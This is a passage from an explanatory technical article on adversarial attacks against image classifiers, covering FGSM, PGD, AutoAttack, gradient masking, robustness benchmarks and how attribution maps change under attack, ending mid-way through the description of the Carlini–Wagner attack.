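# Testing a model's explanations with adversarial attacks and robustness metrics

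## What is attacked, and what is explained?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the model give a wrong or different prediction. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers use these attacks to measure robustness, which is how reliable a model's predictions remain when its inputs change slightly. They also use them to test explanations of the predictions. After an attack, an explanation may stay stable, change as it should, or mislead the person who relies on it. Most of these tests use image classifiers, and most of the explanations are attribution maps, which score each input feature, such as a pixel, for its part in the prediction.

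### Classifiers, gradients and norms

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier receives the image as a long list of numbers, $x$, with one entry for each pixel and colour channel, and computes a score for every class, called a logit, $z_1, \dots, z_C$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus that of a rival class. The prediction changes once the margin to any rival falls below zero.

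Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. For a correct class $y$, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It can also compute, with the weights fixed, how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry of the input. These input derivatives form the input gradient. For each pixel, it gives the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss, and how steeply.

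An attack also needs a limit on the size of the change it makes, which is commonly measured with one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry in the change, the ℓ2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Suppose an attack shifts each of the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image by 0.01. The change measures 0.01 in ℓ∞, 0.28 in ℓ2 and 7.84 in ℓ1. Shifting a single pixel by 0.28 gives the same ℓ2 size, but an ℓ∞ size 28 times larger and an ℓ1 size 28 times smaller. The largest change an attack may make is called the perturbation budget, ε, and its value is hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used.

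### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". They posed the attack as a search for the smallest change $r$ that makes a classifier $f$ assign an image $x$ to a chosen class $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x+r \in [0,1]^m .$$

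The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in the valid range. Solving this problem exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for class $l$. For every network and image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one demonstration, the image classifier AlexNet labelled a series of slightly altered pictures "ostrich".

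Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer between models. Examples made for one small network caused 20.3% errors on another with a different architecture, while slightly stronger random noise caused none. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size, and the same direction can harm more than one network.

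*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple account of why such directions exist. In a linear model with score $w^\top x$, adding a change $\eta$ to the input adds $w^\top \eta$ to the score. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed ε in magnitude, the score increases most when every entry moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ inputs and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the increase is $\varepsilon m n$. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. Random noise lacks this effect because its contributions tend to cancel. In a test on logistic regression, a linear model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, changes with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

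Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them. This led them to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead.

The success of FGSM does not establish why it works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the linear explanation. The networks it studies are piecewise linear, so one can count the linear pieces along a straight line from an image to its adversarial counterpart. There would be only one piece if the network were linear around the image, but the line crossed many, and FGSM directions tended to cross them more densely than random directions did. The linear argument still holds for linear models, but it is at best an incomplete explanation of what happens in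 deep networks.

### How attribution methods compute a map

The plain gradient is the oldest of the common methods for deep image classifiers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the same linear model, in which the magnitude of a weight shows how much its pixel matters to the class score. A deep network has no such weights, but near a given image its score is approximately a linear function of the pixels, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The paper's saliency map takes the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, keeps the largest value across the channels. Computing the map requires one backpropagation pass.

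Such maps tend to look noisy, and several methods modify them. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by its pixel's value to try to capture what the pixel contributes, not just how sensitive the score is to it. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, typically around 50, each with different random noise added.

Gradients can also miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example: $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives no credit to the only feature there is. Multiplying by the input does not help, since the product is still zero. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $b$ that stands for the absence of features, often a black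 image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt ,$$

where $g_i(t)$ is the derivative of the model's output with respect to feature $i$, taken at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $b$ to $x$.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the increase in the function. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

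Class activation mapping (CAM) assigns importance to regions of an image. The late layers of a convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers of that period, produce coarse grids that record where in the image certain patterns occur. CAM adds these grids together, weighting each by its learned importance for the class, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. It works only with networks that average each grid into a single number before the final layer. GradCAM removes that restriction by using the gradient of the class score, averaged over each grid, as that grid's weight.

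LIME and SHAP need no gradients. LIME divides an image into segments, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's probability for the predicted class each time, by default about 2,000 times. It then fits a linear model to these results and uses the coefficients as the segments' scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added to a reference input, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. The number of evaluations needed for an exact calculation doubles with each extra feature, so a version called KernelSHAP estimates the values with a weighted regression similar to LIME's.

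### Completeness

An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the class score, or to the difference between the class score at the input and at a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares the main methods on this property. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP are complete, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and the CAM family, including GradCAM, are not. Gradient times input is complete when the model is linear. LIME is complete only under the settings that turn it into KernelSHAP, which are the right regression weights and no penalty on complexity.

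If an attack lowers a class score by 5 and the baseline stays the same, the scores in a complete map for that class must also fall by 5 in total, so the map has to change. If a method lacks completeness, its map could in principle stay the same while the class score collapsed.

Even so, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it evenly, and both sets of scores add up to 1. The scores also depend on the baseline. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ with a baseline of (0, 0), but gives all the credit to $x_2$ with a baseline of (1, 0). A difference between two maps is therefore evidence about the model only if both maps used the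 same method and settings.

### Where attack and explanation meet

FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the loss, while the plain-gradient map uses the gradient of a class score. The two are close relatives. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y) = \sum_c (p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y])\, \nabla_x z_c ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c = y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. So the gradient that guides the attack is a weighted sum of the gradients that explain the individual logits. With only two classes, it is the gradient of the margin between them, multiplied by a negative number. A single backpropagation pass produces either one.

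FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, while the plain-gradient map uses only its magnitude. Simonyan and colleagues came close to describing an attack when they interpreted large derivatives as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Other explanation methods overlap less with attacks. Integrated Gradients also collects gradients far from the input, and LIME and SHAP use only the output's response to larger changes.

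In *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on image classifiers, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) call explainability and vulnerability to attack "intrinsically linked". They say an attribution map should change very little when a small change to the input leaves the prediction the same, but should change significantly when an attack flips the prediction.

Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, points out that once a prediction flips from "dog" to "cat", the explanation is about why the model chose "cat". In one of his examples, a photograph of a dog and a cat, GradCAM highlights the dog when it explains the class "Labrador" and the cat when it explains "tabby cat", although the image is the same. An explanation may therefore change after a successful attack simply because the predicted class changed.

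### What an attacker may want

An attacker can treat the prediction and the explanation separately. Noppel classifies attacks by whether the attacker ignores, preserves or alters each of them. Preserving both is no attack, and the combinations of interest are these:

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | alter | ignore |
| Explanation-preserving | alter | preserve |
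| Prediction-preserving | preserve | alter |
| Explanation-only | ignore | alter |
| Dual | alter | alter |

An attacker who targets a prediction can force a particular class or settle for any wrong one. An attacker who targets an explanation has more options, and may aim for one fixed map, push the map as far as possible from the original, or compute a separate target for each image, such as an inverted copy of its original map. Unlike a predicted class, a map can change by degrees, so any test needs an explanation distance, a number for how much two maps differ. Noppel's classification also covers attackers who tamper with the training data or the model itself, but FGSM and PGD change only the input.

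The prediction-only attack, which includes ordinary FGSM and PGD, is the central case here. It shows what happens to a map when the attacker targets only the prediction. The other attacks are necessary for interpreting the result. If maps changed every time FGSM flipped a prediction, a change in the map could serve as a warning of that attack. But an attacker who knew about this check could evade it if an explanation-preserving attack can flip the prediction and keep the map in place. A dual attack pairs the wrong prediction with a map of the attacker's choosing, perhaps one that makes the error look reasonable.

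Prediction-preserving attacks raise the opposite problem, false alarms. Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, illustrate it with a chest X-ray of a patient with COVID-19. After a change too small for a person to see, the model still detects the infection correctly, but the attribution map is different, and a physician who relied on it could misread the disease. The explanation-only attack also targets the map but doesn't require the prediction to stay the same, which makes it the direct counterpart of the prediction-only attack.

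## How do FGSM and PGD measure a model's robustness?

An ordinary attack on a prediction keeps the model's weights fixed and searches the inputs within a budget ε of the original for one that raises the loss enough to change the prediction. FGSM takes a single step, while PGD takes many small steps and can restart from other points. The share of inputs the model still classifies correctly after the attack is a measure of its robustness, but it also depends on how good the search was.

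### FGSM

Close to an input $x$, the loss is approximately a linear function of the change $\delta$:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to entry $i$. As with the score of a linear model, the sum is largest under an ℓ∞ budget when each entry moves by the full ε in the direction of its own derivative:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)) .$$

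This is the FGSM formula. Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

For example, a model with three inputs might compute the score $w^\top x$ with $w = (0.5, -1, 2)$ and predict the positive class when the score is above zero. At $x = (0.4, 0.2, 0.1)$, the score is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.2. If the positive class is correct, raising the loss means lowering the score, so each entry moves against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.1, the new input is (0.3, 0.3, 0) and its score is 0.15 − 0.3 + 0 = −0.15, so the prediction flips. The score falls by 0.35, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of $w$ (0.1 × 3.5).

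Using the sign of the gradient lowers the score more than using the gradient itself. A step along the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry has size 0.1, would change the input by (−0.025, 0.05, −0.1) and lower the score only to −0.0625, because the first two entries would change by less than the allowed 0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other change within the budget increases the model's loss more. For a deep network it is an approximation, but often good enough to fool the model. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

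The formula above is untargeted, since any wrong class will do. To force a chosen class $t$, the attacker lowers the loss for $t$ instead, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t)) .$$

In both versions, the attacker then clips any pixel outside the valid range. FGSM needs only one backpropagation pass, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method is meant to be fast. FGSM moves every pixel that has a non-zero derivative by the full ε, even where a much smaller change would be enough. Finding the smallest change therefore requires a different kind of attack.

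### PGD

A network's gradient changes as the input moves, so the direction that FGSM picks at the start may be a poor one by the end of the step. PGD recomputes the gradient along the way. The usual ℓ∞ version works like this:

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every entry by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget: an entry that is now more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value.
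4. Clip any entry that lies outside the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If the prediction has not changed, restart from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any of the runs succeeds.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

where Π stands for the projection and clipping. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. A pixel with an original value of 3 could range from −5 to 11 under the budget alone, and clipping narrows this to 0 to 11. If the pixel stands at 10 and its derivative is positive, the step takes it to 12 and the projection brings it back to 11.

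A targeted PGD attack replaces $y$ with $t$ in the loss and subtracts each step instead of adding it. Under an ℓ2 budget, each step scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, and the projection shrinks the total change if its ℓ2 norm exceeds the budget.

On the three-input model above, PGD does no better than FGSM. The gradient is the same everywhere, so with enough steps every PGD run ends at (0.3, 0.3, 0). The extra steps help only when the gradient changes within the perturbation budget, as it does in deep networks.

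### Attack and training as one problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $S$ is the set of allowed changes and the expectation is an average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, and FGSM and PGD are two ways of approximating it. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low on the attacked inputs. If the inner maximum for an input is small enough, no allowed change can alter the model's prediction.

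That guarantee requires finding the maximum loss, and a gradient search may get stuck at a lower peak. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, yet their final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out isolated peaks with much higher losses.

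Their results also show the danger of training and testing with FGSM alone. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Testing these networks only with FGSM would overstate their robustness.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Inputs that the model misclassifies before the attack also count as failures, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is the accuracy without any attack.

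The goal is to measure the share of inputs for which no allowed change causes an error. A successful attack proves that an input falls outside this share, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the input belongs to it, because a better search might have succeeded. The robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

For example, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained two networks, one to classify MNIST digits and the other to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Researchers usually give CIFAR-10 budgets as fractions of the pixel range, such as 8/255 (about 0.031).

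| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

The network and the budget stay the same within each column, and only the search improves. On CIFAR-10, FGSM alone would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 10 points.

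A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no allowed change can alter the prediction, and some networks are trained to make such proofs possible. One MNIST model has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. The strongest attack reported in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lowers its accuracy to 93.96%, so the model's true robust accuracy is between these two figures.

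RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy under attack is proven to be at least 32.24% and shown by actual attacks to be at most 32.64%. These bounds are very close, but the model's accuracy on clean images is only 44.73%. The leaderboard gives no proven lower bound for its most robust models.

### Step size, number of steps and loss

Whoever runs PGD chooses several of its settings, and a poor choice makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, often below the value that a better search reaches. An attack that runs for many steps can therefore still be weak.

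Croce and Hein's alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε to explore the allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found. The user chooses only the number of iterations. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six ordinary versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

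The choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. With cross-entropy loss, the version of ordinary PGD that most often did best left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Switching to a margin-based loss lowered the average to 50.42%. Replacing ordinary PGD with Auto-PGD lowered it by less than 1 point under either loss.

Cross-entropy can fail because its gradient shrinks when the model is very confident. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by $-(1 - p_y)$. If the correct logit is 10 and the other is 0, the factor $1 - p_y$ is about 0.00005. Multiplying both logits by 20 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the factor falls to about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The attack then has no gradient to follow, although the model is just as easy to fool as before.

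A loss equal to the negative margin, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, does not saturate in this way, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed that dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} ,$$

where $r$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. With logits of 10, 7 and 3 and the first class correct, the loss is −3/7, and multiplying all three by 20 makes no difference.

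Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack's loss function. One CIFAR-10 defence had a clean accuracy of 93.52%. Its accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and zero under a targeted attack with a version of the DLR loss.

### Gradient masking

A saturated loss is one case of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially.

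Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and an attack can't use the ordinary gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the prediction, but replaced it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The encoding's designers had reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that remained for Mądry and colleagues' network, which had no encoding.

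Other defences used randomness. One randomly resized and padded each ImageNet photograph before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over many random transformations, a method called Expectation over Transformation. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs.

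PixelDefend used a generative model to clean each image before classification, and computing gradients through that long process was impractical. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 46%, but an attack using BPDA reduced it to 9%.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking, and the new attacks did not undermine its reported robustness.

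Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking. They are that

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access;
- an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none;
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

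Thermometer encoding already showed the second sign in its designers' own tests. Examples made against a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under the direct attack. An attacker with full access can also use those examples, so the direct attack must have been weak.

An evaluation is faulty if it reports an accuracy that is impossible at the given budget. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 with pixel values between 0 and 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the classes apart.

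A model that shows none of these signs may still have obfuscated gradients. Researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject random noise, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it misses some cases.

### AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues designed their attacks around each defence. Such adaptive attacks are the most convincing test, but they take time and skill. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning, and they combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack:

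- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes;
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error, aimed at the same nine classes;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 random trials, guided only by the model's scores.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks matters because a defence that stops one often fails to stop another. Against k-Winners-Take-All, a CIFAR-10 defence, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

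Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

AutoAttack remains the usual test in 2026. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs all four of its attacks, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports AutoAttack alongside FGSM and PGD with 20 and 100 steps. Papers still differ in how they run it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, one of the four, and tests on a quarter of the images, which makes its figures about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.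 Small differences between models from different papers are therefore weak evidence that one is more robust.

AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A faster attack in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) had a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of the 105 robust models tested. k-Winners-Take-All had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack, but further runs of Auto-PGD and Square Attack lowered it to 7.40%.

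### RobustBench and the best figure on CIFAR-10

RobustBench tests submitted models with AutoAttack. It generally accepts only models that have non-zero gradients with respect to their input, contain no randomness and don't run an optimisation loop when making a prediction. These rules exclude many of the designs that defeated gradient attacks without making models much more robust. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, known as the best known robust accuracy.

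On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the top model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a best known robust accuracy of 73.71%. The model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), is a large convolutional network trained partly on 300 million synthetic images. RobustBench lists the network of Mądry and colleagues with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. An ordinarily trained network has a robust accuracy of zero, despite a clean accuracy of 94.78%.

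The second-placed model shows why the leaderboard needs adaptive attacks. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to the top network that makes its internal features sparser. The paper reports 78.21% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps. The leaderboard's version scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but only 73.10% under Auto-PGD combined with BPDA. Another entry, built on an existing robust network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack alone but fell to 64.20% when the evaluators added adversarial examples made against that network.

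The leaderboard may lag behind the field. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models in this category, none published after 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure that the leaderboard does not list. Its adversarially trained transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolutions, reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. The model has no unusual component that would obviously cause masking, but AutoAttack is the only strong test of its robustness. The best robust accuracy is therefore about 74 to 75%, roughly 20 points below the same models' clean accuracy.

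Even a perfect model would probably not score 100%. In a small study reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, people classified only about 90% of AutoAttack images correctly. The attack had changed the other 10% or so enough that the original label no longer fitted, so some of the "errors" a benchmark counts against a model are reasonable answers. The paper's scaling laws, which extrapolate from model size, data and computing power, also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

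### Weak attacks and explanations

A weak attack can also make an explanation look stable. Suppose a model's cross-entropy loss has saturated and its gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image. The prediction stays the same, as does the attribution map if the explanation method uses no randomness. A researcher who recorded only these results would report a robust model with perfectly stable explanations, even though the attack had not changed the image. PGD with a random start would change the image, but with a zero gradient it would add only random noise, which networks tolerate far better than adversarial changes.

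In this example the gradients of the logits can be normal. Only the factors that combine them into the loss gradient have vanished, so the map looks sensible even though the attack failed. Thermometer encoding, by contrast, puts the staircase inside the model, so the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels are zero almost everywhere. A plain-gradient map would therefore be blank before and after the attack. The two maps would match, but neither would show how the model reached its prediction.

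Studies of attacked explanations often separate images whose prediction changed from those whose prediction held, and a weak attack also biases this split. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, FGSM lowers accuracy by 31.2 points and PGD with 20 steps lowers it by 41.5. A study that used only FGSM would therefore count about a tenth of the test images as stable even though PGD changes their predictions. The images that a weak attack does flip probably have the smallest margins, so their explanation maps may not be typical of the rest.

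A test of explanations needs to report the same details as a test of robustness: the norm and budget, the loss, the step size, the number of steps and restarts, and the share of predictions that changed. It should also include an attack that uses no gradients and a run that increases the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy never reaches zero, the attack isn't working properly, and unchanged explanation maps are not evidence that the explanations are stable.

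## What is the smallest change that alters a prediction, and how does it compare attacks?

Robust accuracy depends on a budget that the researcher chooses in advance. Another way to measure robustness is to find the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction, called the minimal perturbation. Its size is the input's distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the model's two highest logits are equal. It depends only on the model, the input and the norm. Attacks can only approximate this distance, and the attack that comes closest is the strongest on that input.

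### Smallest change or fixed budget

Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem for a chosen class and the ℓ2 norm. For an input $x$ that the model assigns to class $k$, the version that allows any other class and any norm is

$$\min_\delta \lVert \delta \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to } \max_{c \neq k} z_c(x+\delta) \geq z_k(x+\delta) \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^m .$$

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, so it ends just past the decision boundary. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD raises the loss as far as its budget allows, so it often ends well past the boundary. This difference affects comparisons of attribution maps before and after an attack. After PGD, the map may explain a wrong class that scores far above the others, whereas after a minimum-norm attack it explains a prediction where the top two classes have almost equal scores.

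Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, point out that a single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the accuracy at every budget ε. That accuracy is the share of correctly classified inputs whose smallest successful change is larger than ε. With PGD, the researcher has to repeat the attack for each new budget.

### The exact answer for a linear model

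For a linear model, the smallest change that flips a prediction can be calculated exactly. The three-input model with weights (0.5, −1, 2) has a score of 0.2 at (0.4, 0.2, 0.1), and its prediction flips when the score reaches zero. An ℓ∞ change of size ε lowers the score by at most 3.5ε, so the smallest change needed is 0.2/3.5, or about 0.057. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 also flips the prediction, but its change is 75% larger than necessary.

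Under the ℓ2 norm, the most efficient change is along the weight vector, and it lowers the score by 2.29, the vector's Euclidean length, per unit of distance. Under the ℓ1 norm, the most efficient change alters only the input with the largest weight.

| Norm | Smallest change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.057, 0.057, −0.057) | 0.2/3.5 ≈ 0.057 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.019, 0.038, −0.076) | 0.2/2.29 ≈ 0.087 |
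| ℓ1 | (0, 0, −0.1) | 0.2/2 = 0.1 |

In each case, the size of the smallest change is the score divided by a norm of the weights: the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ change, the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 change and the ℓ∞ norm for an ℓ1 change. All three sizes describe the same model at the same input, so a distance of 0.1 in one paper and 0.057 in another may differ only because the papers used different norms.

With several classes, the predicted class has a separate boundary with each of the others. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that in a linear model, the distance to each boundary is the difference between the two classes' logits divided by the norm of the difference between their weights. The class with the second-highest logit therefore may not have the nearest boundary. For example, the boundary with a class whose logit trails by 1 is 0.5 away if the weight difference has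 norm 2, but the boundary with a class that trails by 2 is only 0.2 away if the norm is 10.

### How attacks approximate the answer for a deep network

Deep networks have no such formula. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that attacking a classifier built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, so practical attacks approximate the smallest change.

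DeepFool applies the linear formula repeatedly. At each step, it uses the gradients at the current point to build a linear approximation of the network, then moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation. It repeats this until the prediction changes. Because the last step often lands exactly on the boundary, the attack enlarges the total change by 2% to cross it. One step finds the smallest change on a linear model, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest change on a deep network.

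"DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" measured each change as a fraction of the image's own ℓ2 norm. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the average was 0.20 for DeepFool, 0.25 for the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues, and 1.0 for FGSM. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, it was 0.0019 for DeepFool and 0.047 for FGSM. The comparison disadvantages FGSM, which is designed for ℓ∞ and had to use one value of ε for all images, large enough to fool the model on 90% of them. Even so, the results show that FGSM can greatly overstate the smallest change needed to alter a prediction.

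The attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, usually called C&W after its inventors, Carlini and Wagner, minimises the size of the change and a penalty together. For a target class $t$, it solves

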